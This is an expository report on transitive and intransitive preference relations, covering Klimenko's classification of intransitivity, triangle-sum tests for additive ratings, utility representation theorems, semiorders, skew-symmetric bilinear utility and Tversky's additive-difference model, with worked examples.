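# Transitive and Intransitive Preferences, and When One Can Stand In for the Other

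## Preferences, rankings and the kinds of intransitivity

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one someone prefers or that neither comes first. Economists use such relations to describe consumers, and philosophers ask which ones a rational person could hold. The same mathematics covers contests, where "B over A" means that B beats A. A relation is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. Transitivity, which standard utility theory assumes, lets us rank the options from worst to best. The relation in rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Other relations are transitive only among the available options, and become intransitive when the options or the circumstances change.

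### The basic terms

A woman comparing coffee and tea strictly prefers coffee (coffee ≻ tea) if she finds it better, and is indifferent (coffee ∼ tea) if she finds the two equally good. In either case, she finds coffee at least as good as tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats "at least as good as" as basic and derives the other two relations from it. She strictly prefers coffee if it is at least as good as tea but tea is not at least as good as coffee, and she is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.

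Her preferences are complete if she has a verdict on all three pairs, and indifference counts as a verdict. They are incomplete if she ranks coffee above tea and tea above water but has no idea how coffee compares with water. Some pairs may never get a verdict. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The definitions below assume that preferences are complete.

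If a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, transitivity requires that she also prefer coffee to water. If she prefers water to coffee instead, she has the strict cycle coffee ≻ tea ≻ water ≻ coffee. Whichever drink she picks, she likes another one better.

### Order and strength

A ranking gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In the transitive case, coffee could get 3, tea 2 and water 1. Giving coffee 100 instead would leave the ranking unchanged, because only the order matters. Economists call these numbers utilities. In some uses of the word, differences between utilities also measure the strength of preferences, much as the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as that between 27 and 29.

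Preference strength can also be defined for a pair of options without assigning a number to either one. A graded preference ρ(A,B) measures how strongly someone prefers A to B. It is positive if they prefer A, zero if they are indifferent and negative if they prefer B, and ρ(B,A) = −ρ(A,B). Klimenko calls this a co-ranking in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015). He wanted one vocabulary for law, biology, economics and thermodynamics, and started from comparisons because they are all that anyone can observe in many of these fields.

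Some graded preferences do reduce to numbers on single options. "Taller by" is one. If B stands 3 centimetres above A and C stands 4 above B, then C stands 7 above A, and a height for each person reproduces all three figures. A graded preference of this sort is additive: there are ratings r such that ρ(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) for every pair. (Klimenko's term is "absolutely transitive".) The test is to go round a triangle and add up. With ratings, the triangle sum

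ρ(A,B) + ρ(B,C) + ρ(C,A)

becomes r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A), which is zero. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, draw the consequence: a triangle sum other than zero means that no single score per option can reproduce the comparisons. The converse also holds if the data include every pair, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed: when all the triangle sums are zero, ratings exist.

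Now take three options with

ρ(B,A) = 1, ρ(C,B) = 1, ρ(C,A) = 1.

An example used throughout this report has a transitive order, but no ratings fit its strengths. B beats A, C beats B, and C beats A, each with strength 1. The numbers 1, 2, 3 correctly rank A, B, C from worst to best. To fit the strengths, ratings would need r(B) − r(A) = 1 and r(C) − r(B) = 1, hence r(C) − r(A) = 2, but C beats A with strength 1. The triangle sum is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

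Jiang and colleagues illustrate this fault with an analogy to exchange rates. In the analogy, the strength of a preference is the base-2 logarithm of the number of units of one good that one unit of another buys. The three numbers then describe a market in which one C buys two B, one B buys two A, and one C buys two A. A trader who starts with one C can exchange it for two B, those for four A, and those for two C. No price list fits this market, even though its order of value, with C above B and B above A, contains no cycle.

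How much the mismatch matters depends on what the 1s represent. If they record only who won, their size carries no information. Jiang and colleagues note that when every comparison counts as +1 or −1, the triangle sum always has size 1 (a transitive triple) or size 3 (a cycle), never zero. Every transitive triple of plain wins therefore fails the additivity test, and one may as well write ρ(C,A) = 2. But if the 1s measure something, such as the dollars a person would pay for each swap, writing 2 falsifies a measurement. Klimenko notes more generally that, with three options, raising the long comparison to the sum of the two short ones always restores additivity but changes the magnitude of the preference.

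Additive preferences are also rare, at least by a count of dimensions. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) compares the n(n−1)/2 numbers needed to specify a graded preference on n options with the n−1 that a set of ratings leaves free. That is 3 against 2 for three options and 45 against 9 for ten. Klimenko similarly concludes that when only comparisons are known, the preferences are most likely intransitive or liable to become so. The count supports the claim that exact additivity would be a coincidence if nothing enforced it, but often something does. Differences in height are additive because each body has a height, and arbitrage pulls exchange rates into line. The count also doesn't show how far preferences depart from additivity in any actual case.

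### From failed indifference to strict cycles

Klimenko sorts intransitive preferences along three axes: how strict the violation is, where among the options it sits, and whether it shows at present.

In the mildest violation of transitivity, only indifference is intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste a difference of one grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last. Klimenko gives a legal example, in which an employee who sees a fire can do nothing, call the fire service, or fight the fire. He is free to choose between calling and fighting. He is also free to choose between fighting and doing nothing, since the law does not oblige him to risk his life. But he must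 call if the choice is between calling and doing nothing.

Four grades lead from there to the full cycle.

| Klimenko's term | Pattern | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A ∼ B ∼ C ≻ A | Strict preferences chain together; only indifference fails to |
| Semi-weak | A ≻ B ∼ C ≻ A | No chain of strict preferences closes on itself |
| Semi-strict | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, with A ∼ C and B ∼ D | No three options form a strict cycle |
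| Strict | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | None of these |

The semi-strict grade exists only because of ties. Suppose someone has a strict cycle of four, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. If they prefer C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If they prefer A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument applies to B and D, so there is no strict cycle of three only if A ties with C and B ties with D. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, so for someone who is never indifferent, checking triples is enough to detect any cycle.

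Klimenko regards the weak and semi-weak grades as minor, for a good reason: they are what a transitive preference looks like through a blurred lens. Break the ties in the right direction and a consistent order appears. Suppose a tenant scores flats on size and on location, adds up the differences, and ignores any difference of less than 1.5 points on either criterion. Flat A scores 1 for size and 2 for location, B scores 2 and 0, C scores 3 and 1. He prefers A to B, because he notices only the two points of location. He prefers C to A, because he notices only the two points of size. Between B and C he notices nothing. That is the semi-weak pattern, and behind it stand the plain totals 4 for C, 3 for A and 2 for B, which would settle the tie in C's favour. (For the employee at the fire this rescue is less convincing. His freedom to choose is part of the rule and does not come from a failure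 to see some finer difference.)

A strict cycle can't be repaired this way, because it has no ties to break. Blurred perception can produce strict cycles too. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher George Schumm, a woman compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, finding the other colours equally attractive; box 2 to box 3 for its green ball; and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 with a threshold of 1.5, the numbers Klimenko uses for a similar case, reproduce these preferences. For red, green and blue respectively, box 1 scores 3, 2, 1; box 2 scores 1, 3, 2; and box 3 scores 2, 1, 3. In each pair, exactly one colour differs by enough to notice. On any one colour, she violates transitivity only weakly, as the coffee drinker does, but the three weak violations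 together make a strict cycle, even though each box's scores total 6. Klimenko takes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng the general result that thresholds on a single criterion produce only weak violations, while thresholds on several criteria usually produce strict ones.

Strict cycles can also arise without any blurring, from rules that each make sense. Klimenko imagines safety regulations for the manager of an industrial site on fire. Staff must stay while there is no immediate danger, so monitoring the fire beats evacuating. The manager must lead efforts to contain the emergency, so fighting the fire beats monitoring it. Staff must leave when there is significant danger, and fighting a fire is dangerous, so evacuating beats fighting. One could object that the rules apply to different situations, since the danger arises only once somebody fights the fire. Whether comparisons made under different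 conditions can form a genuine cycle is a separate dispute.

### Cycles among neighbours and cycles among distant options

How much of a ranking can be kept depends on where the cycles occur. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who reach no consistent verdict on hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and none on caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Klimenko calls this local intransitivity. If the close options are treated as equivalent, the groups can still be ranked, just as a league table can be right about the top and bottom teams when the order in the middle is inconsistent.

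Global intransitivity is the reverse, with a clean order within any small neighbourhood of options that fails only when distant options are compared. The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, another of the encyclopedia's cases, wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, but never down, and each increase earns him $10,000 for additional pain too small to matter. Every step looks worth taking, but at setting 1,000 he would give back all the money to return to 0.

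Nothing is wrong with his preferences over a short stretch of the dial, but his cycle can be reduced to three settings. Going up from zero, he must reach a first setting, k + 1, that he does not prefer to off. If he is not indifferent between k + 1 and off, he prefers off to k + 1, k + 1 to k, and k to off. Settings k and k + 1 are neighbours, but off is far away, so an observer who watched him choose only between neighbouring settings would never find the cycle. A ranking fitted to those choices would put 1,000 at the top.

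Klimenko calls intransitivity "strong" only when strict cycles occur both in every small neighbourhood and across the whole range. Neither remedy works in that case, because grouping options leaves cycles between the groups, and looking only at a small neighbourhood leaves cycles within it.

### Cycles that do not show

The third axis distinguishes the rules behind a preference from the outcomes they produce. An additive preference can never form a cycle, whatever options are added, because differences of ratings always sum to zero around a triangle. A preference is currently transitive if it has no violations on the options and conditions now present, and potentially intransitive if its rules can produce a violation under other conditions. A preference can be both at once, and this is the case that misleads people.

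The rule "the higher throw wins" produces no cycle for many sets of dice, but it does for a set given by Klimenko. Die A carries the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B carries 3, 5 and 7, and die C carries 1, 6 and 8, with each number on two opposite faces. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each with probability 5/9. Someone who had only A and B could rank them correctly and still wrongly conclude that the rule never produces a cycle.

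Finding no cycle among a few options is therefore weak evidence about the rule, and it is weaker still because random choices often produce no cycle. Comparing three options in pairs, with one winner per pair, has eight possible results, and Luo and Liu count six of them as transitive. Picking each winner by coin toss would thus give a transitive result three-quarters of the time.

The running example is currently transitive, since its options can be ranked A, B, C. If its strengths are real measurements, it is also potentially intransitive in Klimenko's sense, meaning that combining it with a second, wholly transitive consideration can produce a strict cycle. An additive preference with the same order would remain free of cycles when combined in the same way. Two people can therefore make all the same choices now, but only one of them may end up with cyclic choices once a second consideration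 is added.

The remaining entry in Klimenko's list under this heading, near-transitive evolution, differs from the others because it is a property of a process over time. An intransitive system evolves this way if a transitive system reproduces its changes reasonably well for a fixed period. For example, competing firms or species might seem to get steadily fitter for a long time, under rules that will eventually bring them back to where they started. The definition doesn't specify how close a match counts as "reasonably" good or which transitive system to use, so anyone applying it has to specify both, along with the length of the period.

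Three questions apply to any preference relation. Does it have a ranking, or ratings that also match the strengths of the preferences? If it has a ranking today, does the ranking still hold when the options or conditions change? And if the system itself is changing, how long will a current ranking predict what it does?

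## When a preference relation has a ranking or a utility

On a finite set of options, a preference relation has a ranking exactly when it is complete and transitive. Infinite sets need an extra condition. Relations that are not transitive still allow weaker numerical descriptions, the weakest of which assigns a separate number to each pair of options.

Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) covers most of the theorems below. He starts from strict preference and counts every other pair as indifferent, including pairs that a person is unsure about or cannot compare. Gaps in someone's preferences then tend to show up as intransitive indifference.

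### Finite and countable sets

We can rank a finite set of options by counting how many others each one beats. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x beats everything y beats, as well as y itself, so x has a higher count. If x ∼ y, transitivity implies that they beat the same options, so their counts are equal. For example, if coffee ≻ tea ≻ water, coffee beats two drinks, tea beats one and water beats none.

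Counting fails on an infinite set, because one option can beat infinitely many others. If the set is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list, weights can replace the counts. Give the first option on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and score each option by the total weight of the options it beats. No total exceeds 1, and the argument works as before. Fishburn's proof instead places the options on the number line one at a time. Each new option goes above all the earlier ones, below them all, or at a fraction between its two neighbours, where there is always one free.

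Both conditions are necessary. A strict cycle would need u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(water) > u(coffee), which no numbers satisfy. Fishburn illustrates the other kind of failure with someone who thinks that $1,000 is about the best amount for a grant and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. She prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. If $1,080 gets the same number as $950 and the same number as $955, then $950 and $955 also get the same number, which fails to represent her preference for $955. Fishburn remarks that the standard conditions require people to have "a rather uncanny power of preferential judgment".

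### Uncountable sets

Complete and transitive preferences may still lack a utility when the options, like the points of a line or a plane, cannot all be put in a list, even an infinite one. The standard example is lexicographic order, which ranks pairs of numbers the way a dictionary ranks two-letter words. For instance, no utility can represent the preferences of a patient who compares treatments by the chance of survival, which can be any real number between 0 and 1, and considers comfort, scored 1 or 2, only to break exact ties.

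Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, show why no utility u can represent such preferences. For every survival chance a, u(a,2) must exceed u(a,1), so there is an interval between them on the number line. If b is a higher chance than a, then u(b,1) must exceed u(a,2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. Every interval contains a fraction, and no two intervals share one, so every real number between 0 and 1 would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

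The argument needs only two levels of comfort. The problem arises because survival, the more important criterion, varies continuously. If survival came in whole percentage points and comfort were any number from 0 to 1, the number of points plus half the comfort value would be a utility. The patient's preferences are consistent, but the real numbers cannot represent them. Rizza finds simple utilities for the lexicographic plane by allowing values outside the real numbers. For example, if ε is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, then a + εc is a utility for survival chance a and comfort c.

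Fishburn gives the exact condition for a real-valued utility. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy order density, which requires a countable set of options Z such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z is no better than x and no worse than y. For a person who always wants more money, the fractional amounts form such a set. No such set exists for the patient, because nothing lies between (a,1) and (a,2), so Z would need a separate member for every survival chance and could not be countable. Fishburn admits that order density has no simple intuitive meaning.

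In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition that is easier to judge. Preferences are continuous if a strict preference for x over y still holds after any small enough change to x or y. Debreu's theorem is that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods have a continuous utility. The patient's preferences are not continuous, because she prefers (0.9, 2) to (0.9, 1), but any cut in the first treatment's survival chance, however small, reverses her preference.

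Dean's proof of a simple version shows how continuity produces order density. Suppose x ≻ y and no bundle lies strictly between them in preference. The midpoint of the line from x to y must then be at least as good as x or no better than y. It replaces x in the first case and y in the second, and the new line is halved in the same way. As the halving continues, the two ends converge to a single point. By continuity, that point is at least as good as x and no better than y, which contradicts x ≻ y. So some bundle always lies strictly between x and y, and by continuity at least one such bundle belongs to the countable set of bundles whose quantities are all fractions.

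A utility function can be discontinuous even when the preferences it represents are continuous. For someone who wants as much as possible of a good that comes in amounts x from 0 to 2, Fishburn considers the function that equals x up to 1 and x + 1 above 1. This function ranks the amounts correctly, but its jump at 1 reflects nothing in her preferences. Debreu proved that if continuous preferences have a utility function, they have a continuous one. His first proof had a gap, which he fixed in 1964. Economists care about this result because a continuous utility function reaches a maximum among the bundles a consumer can afford.

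### Lotteries

So far only the order of the utilities has meant anything. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got more out of preferences by asking about lotteries, which yield each outcome with a given probability. In Fishburn's version of their theorem, preferences over lotteries must satisfy three conditions:

1. They are complete and transitive.
2. If P ≻ Q, then mixing both with a third lottery R in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged (independence).
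3. If P ≻ Q ≻ R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture is worse (the Archimedean condition).

These three conditions hold exactly when there is a utility u for which the utility of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts: u(αP + (1 − α)Q) = αu(P) + (1 − α)u(Q). Any other utility with this property has the form au + b, where a > 0. Order density follows from the three conditions.

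To find the numbers, we assign 0 to water and 1 to coffee, then ask the drinker what chance of coffee, with water otherwise, she finds exactly as good as tea. If she says 70 per cent, tea gets 0.7. The step from water to tea is then 7/3 times the step from tea to coffee, and changing the zero or the unit does not alter that ratio. The ratio describes the risks she would accept, but it may not describe how much more she enjoys one drink than another. Fishburn treats direct comparisons of preference differences in a separate chapter, with their own axioms.

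A person violates the Archimedean condition if she prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but would take $1 for sure over $2 with any risk of death, however small. Anyone who crosses a road to save a dollar does accept such a risk. Independence is more often in doubt. Klimenko points to the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which people's preferences do not depend linearly on probabilities. He notes that the theories developed to deal with it gave up linearity but kept transitivity.

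### Differences too small to notice

The coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar has no ranking. Tied neighbours would need equal numbers all the way from the first cup to the last, and she is not indifferent between those two. In 1956 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed a structure for such preferences, the semiorder, which leads to a utility with a threshold. Suppose the drinker likes her coffee black, cup n contains n grains, and she notices only differences of more than 100 grains. Let u(n) = −n/100. Then she prefers cup m to cup n exactly when

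u(m) > u(n) + 1.

Cup 0 ties with cup 100 but beats cup 101.

In a semiorder, no option beats itself, and two further conditions hold. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y. And if x ≻ y ≻ z, then every other option w loses to x or beats z. Both conditions hold when x ≻ y means that the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than 1. In the chain x ≻ y ≻ z, x is more than 2 above z, so any w that is not more than 1 below x is more than 1 above z. For the two separate pairs, suppose the condition failed. Then the lead of x over w and the lead of z over y would each be at most 1, so their sum would be at most 2. But that sum equals the lead of x over y plus the lead of z over w, and each of those exceeds 1.

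Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved the converse in 1958, showing that every semiorder on a finite set has a utility with a fixed threshold. The size of the threshold is just a choice of unit.

The drinker's choices imply a finer ranking than she can taste. She cannot tell cup 0 from cup 1, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 101 and is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 101, so cup 0 ranks above cup 1. Every pair of neighbouring cups can be ranked this way by comparing both with a third cup. Fishburn proves that, in any semiorder, ranking the options by such indirect comparisons gives complete and transitive preferences.

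A utility with a threshold may not exist when there are infinitely many options. Suppose each option in an endless list is noticeably better than the one before, and one further option is better than all of them. An ordinary utility can assign 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on to the list, and 1 to the best option. But if each noticeable improvement must add more than 1 to the utility, the utilities in the list grow past every number, so no number is large enough for the best option.

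A fixed threshold also fails if some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose the woman deciding on the grant prefers $960 to $955 and $955 to $950, but is unsure how $1,080 compares with any of them. These preferences violate the condition on chains. Fishburn gives each option an interval instead of a point, with x better than y only if x's whole interval lies above y's. Here $950, $955 and $960 can have the intervals 0 to 0.5, 1 to 1.5 and 2 to 2.5, and $1,080 can have 0 to 3, which overlaps the other three. On a countable set, such intervals exist whenever no option beats itself and the condition on two separate pairs holds. Thresholds on several criteria at once can produce strict cycles, as the boxes of Christmas ornaments showed, and no intervals can represent such cycles.

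### Preferences without cycles

The tenant choosing between three flats prefers C to A and A to B, but is indifferent between B and C. No threshold or set of intervals fits this, since C would have to lie clear above A, and A clear above B, without C lying clear above B. His strict preferences are not transitive, but at least they never close into a cycle. That is enough for a one-way utility, which satisfies

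if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y)

but not necessarily the reverse. On a finite or countable set, Fishburn's results imply that a one-way utility exists exactly when there is no strict cycle. For a finite set, counting works once more, provided that each option's count includes everything it beats through a chain of strict preferences as well as directly. If x ≻ y, then everything below y is also below x. So is y itself, which is not below itself because there are no cycles. Flat C gets 2, flat A gets 1 and flat B gets 0.

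If the tenant takes the available flat with the highest number, he will never strictly prefer one that he turned down. But nobody could reconstruct his preferences from the numbers. C's number is 2 higher than B's, although he is indifferent between them, and only 1 higher than A's, although he prefers C to A.

The weak and semi-weak patterns among Klimenko's four grades of intransitivity therefore allow a one-way utility, but the semi-strict and strict patterns do not. Lexicographic order on the plane is transitive but has no one-way utility either, because Dean's argument never uses the reverse direction, from higher utility to preference. On uncountable sets, a form of order density is again sufficient for a one-way utility, but not necessary. Fishburn's example amounts to a person who prefers one length to another only if it is longer by a whole number of metres. Length is a one-way utility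 for her, yet no countable set of lengths separates all the pairs she ranks.

### Preferences with cycles

When there are strict cycles, no assignment of numbers to single options gives x a higher number than y whenever x beats y. Assigning numbers to pairs always works, with +1 if x beats y, −1 if y beats x and 0 for a tie. Such a function of two options always exists because it just tabulates the preferences, so it is informative only if it has further properties, such as continuity.

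The economist Wayne Shafer showed in 1974 that it can. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, gives Shafer's example for a consumer of three goods, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the quantities in bundle x:

ρ(x,y) = √(x₂/y₁) − √(y₂/x₁) + ln x₃ − ln y₃.

The function is continuous, it rises whenever x contains more of any good, and swapping x and y reverses its sign. For the bundles X = (4, 16, 1), Y = (1, 4, 14) and Z = (4, 4, 4), the formula gives ρ(X,Y) ≈ 0.36, ρ(Y,Z) ≈ 0.25 and ρ(Z,X) ≈ 0.39, which is a strict cycle. So a consumer's preferences can be continuous and always favor more of any good, yet still be cyclic. An additive function of two options reduces to an ordinary utility.

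Preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts people's choices from comparisons, uses both approaches. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes the function of two options as the predominant approach, because it turns the task into classification, where the model predicts the winner of each pair. But nothing in the model makes its predictions transitive. If people's preferences are transitive, the model needs many comparisons to learn that.

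For lotteries, Fishburn found in 1982 a theory that keeps much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's and drops transitivity. The strength of preference between two lotteries is the average strength over the pairs of outcomes they might yield, weighted by probability:

ρ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) ρ(x,y), summed over all outcomes x and y.

This is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It is skew-symmetric because ρ(q,p) = −ρ(p,q), and bilinear because ρ is linear in each lottery. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, traces the formula to a 1961 work by Kreweras and adds that only the unit of ρ is arbitrary. The zero is fixed because it represents indifference.

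Nakamura (2000), in *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles*, sets out three conditions behind the SSB representation. First, if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Second, if p is better than q and at least as good as r, then p is better than every mixture of q and r, with matching rules for "worse" and "indifferent". Third, a symmetry condition lets us scale ρ so that the advantage of p over q equals the disadvantage of q against p. Pištěk (2018), in *Continuous SSB representation of preferences*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a continuous version.

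In one of Nakamura's examples, p beats q with strength 3, q beats r with strength 2, and r beats p with strength 1. A lottery that yields p with probability 1/3, q with probability 1/6 and r with probability 1/2 ties with all three. Its strength is −3/6 + 1/2 = 0 against p, 3/3 − 2/2 = 0 against q, and −1/3 + 2/6 = 0 against r. It therefore also ties with every mixture of them. So a person with cyclic preferences over outcomes can have a lottery that she would not give up for any other available option.

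Nakamura calls a lottery universally indifferent if it ties with every other lottery. He proves that if no such lottery exists and the first two of his conditions hold, then ruling out strict cycles of three lotteries makes all the preferences transitive, including indifference. Preferences like the tenant's, which have no cycles but are not transitive, are then impossible.

### Graded preferences and triangle sums

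The previous section showed that ratings make every triangle sum zero. To prove the converse, that zero sums guarantee ratings, Klimenko fixes one option and measures all the others from it. Call the fixed option O, and let r(X) = ρ(X,O) for every X, so that r(O) = 0. For any A and B, the triangle sum with O is zero:

ρ(A,B) + ρ(B,O) + ρ(O,A) = 0.

Since ρ(O,A) = −ρ(A,O), this rearranges to

ρ(A,B) = ρ(A,O) − ρ(B,O) = r(A) − r(B).

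The proof uses only the triangles that contain O, so with ten options only 36 of the 120 triangles need checking. Choosing a different origin only adds the same constant to every rating. The proof does not require a countable set or continuity, because the strengths are already real numbers. The patient who puts survival first therefore cannot have an additive preference with real strengths, because its ratings would be a utility, and that patient's preference has none.

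In the running example, where B beats A, C beats B and C beats A, each with strength 1, the choice of origin matters. With A as the origin, B and C both get 1, which wrongly makes them equal. With B as the origin, A gets −1 and C gets 1, which puts C ahead of A by 2 instead of 1. With C as the origin, A and B both get −1, which loses the preference for B over A. Each set of ratings matches the two comparisons that involve its origin and misses the third by 1, the size of the triangle sum.

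The theorem does require a strength for every pair. Suppose four teams play only four matches, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by one goal. There is no triangle to check, because no three teams have all played one another, but no ratings fit the results. With missing pairs, the sums around longer loops must be zero as well. (When the strengths are frequencies of choice, researchers usually test weaker, probabilistic forms of transitivity.)

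| Property of the preferences | What represents them | What the numbers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive, on a finite or countable set | A ranking: x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) | Strength of preference |
| Complete and transitive, with a countable order-dense set | The same, and continuous if the preferences are | Strength of preference |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on lotteries | A utility whose average gives the value of a lottery | Strength of preference apart from risk |
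| Semiorder on a finite set | x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1 | Strength of preference |
| No strict cycles, on a finite or countable set | A one-way utility: if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y) | Strength, and which pairs are ties |
| Strict cycles | A number for each pair | Nothing, but there is no number for a single option |
| Graded, with every triangle sum zero | Ratings: ρ(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) | Nothing; only the zero point is arbitrary |

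## How a change of conditions brings out a hidden cycle

Some change in the prices of three options will turn the preference among them into a strict cycle if and only if their triangle sum is nonzero. Klimenko derives this result in an appendix. It holds for any second criterion, not only price, that gives each option a rating and whose differences add to the existing strengths.

### Adding a second criterion

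A shopper is choosing between three mugs that cost the same. She would pay $1 extra to have B instead of A, $1 extra to have C instead of B, and also only $1 extra to have C instead of A. This is the running example with its strengths in dollars, and her order is C, B, A. The shop then takes 80 cents off A and adds 80 cents to C. She still prefers B to A, because B is worth $1 more to her and costs only 80 cents more. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But C now costs $1.60 more than A and is worth only $1 more, so she prefers A to C. The strengths are

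ρ(B,A) = 0.2, ρ(C,B) = 0.2, ρ(A,C) = 0.6,

which is a strict cycle.

In general, adding ratings s changes each strength to

ρ′(A,B) = ρ(A,B) + s(A) − s(B).

The ratings cancel around a triangle, so the triangle sum T = ρ(A,B) + ρ(B,C) + ρ(C,A) stays the same when the ratings change. For the shopper, T is −1 before the price change and −0.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −1 after it.

Ratings can't change T, but they can move it around among the three comparisons. To spread it evenly, set

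s(A) = T/3 − ρ(A,B), s(B) = 0, s(C) = ρ(B,C) − T/3.

Each of the three strengths in the sum then equals T/3. If T is positive, the preferences form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and if T is negative, the cycle runs the other way. If T is zero, it stays zero whatever ratings we add, so no cycle can form. The shopper would need a discount of about 67 cents on A and a surcharge of about 67 cents on C, and each step of her cycle would be worth about 33 cents. Klimenko's construction instead makes two steps equal and sets the third to the remainder of T. The 80-cent change is one of his solutions.

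The shopper's cycle appears only over a middle range of prices. Suppose the discount on A equals the surcharge on C. If both are below 50 cents, she still ranks the items C, B, A. If both are above $1, she ranks them A, B, C. Between those amounts she has a cycle, because her preference between A and C has already reversed and the other two have not. If she had been willing to pay $2 to have C instead of A, all three preferences would have reversed together at $1, and there would have been no cycle.

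The theorem guarantees that a suitable second criterion exists, but not that one will arise in practice. The steps of any cycle on these three options add up to the size of T, so the weakest step is at most a third of it. If someone's valuations fail to add up by three cents, the weakest step of such a cycle is worth at most one cent. If the second criterion separates each pair of options by more than the existing strength of preference between them, the resulting preferences follow that criterion's order and form no cycle.

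Klimenko also states the converse, that every potentially intransitive preference is the sum of a cycle and a set of ratings that hides it. The split isn't unique, since each value of *a* between 50 cents and $1 gives a different one for the shopper.

### Comparing attribute by attribute

Why would anyone's strengths fail to add up in the first place? The psychologist Amos Tversky gave one answer by distinguishing two ways to choose between options with several attributes. In the first, a person scores each option as a whole and compares the totals. In the second, she takes the attributes one at a time, decides how much each difference should count, and adds up the results. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls the second method the additive-difference model. It makes x better than y exactly when

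φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0,

where δᵢ is the lead of x over y on attribute i, in units of subjective value, and φᵢ converts that lead into a contribution to the choice. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and a deficit counts against an option as much as an equal lead counts for it: φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ).

Tversky proved exactly when such preferences are transitive:

1. With one attribute, always.
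2. With two attributes, if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t, so that the two functions are the same apart from the unit of measurement.
3. With three or more attributes, if and only if every function is linear: φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ.

With linear functions, the two methods always give the same answer. The theorem therefore almost rules out transitive preferences for a person who compares options attribute by attribute, considers at least three attributes, and gives large differences more or less than proportionate weight.

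Three job applicants are scored on intelligence, experience and sociability. X has (1, 2, 3), Y has (2, 3, 1) and Z has (3, 1, 2), so each has a total of 6.

| Comparison | Differences | Added up as they are | Squared first, keeping the sign | Ignoring any difference below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | −1, −1, +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Y against Z | −1, +2, −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Z against X | +2, −1, −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

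An employer who squares the differences has the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, even though she uses all the information about every applicant. She gets the same cycle whenever she weighs all three attributes equally and counts a lead of 2 as more than twice a lead of 1. If she counts it as less than twice a lead of 1, the cycle reverses.

The two-attribute case illustrates a hidden cycle. If the employer squares differences but looks only at intelligence and experience, Y beats X by 2, Y beats Z by 3, and Z beats X by 3. Her order is Y, Z, X, the same as the order of the totals (5, 4 and 3). Tversky's second condition explains why the two orders always match: if both attributes go through the same function, a lead on one outweighs a deficit on the other exactly when it is larger. But the triangle sum is −2 + 3 + 3 = 4, not zero. When she also considers sociability, her preferences form the cycle in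 the table.

Tversky's proof for three attributes uses ties. With the attributes in units that make their functions the same, φ, leads of α and β on two attributes exactly offset a deficit of δ on the third when φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(δ). If x ties with y in this way, and y ties with z with leads α′ and β′ and a deficit δ′, transitivity requires x to tie with z, so leads of α + α′ and β + β′ must exactly offset a deficit of δ + δ′. Tversky shows that this is possible for all such leads only if δ = α + β, which means that φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β). A continuous function with this property is linear.

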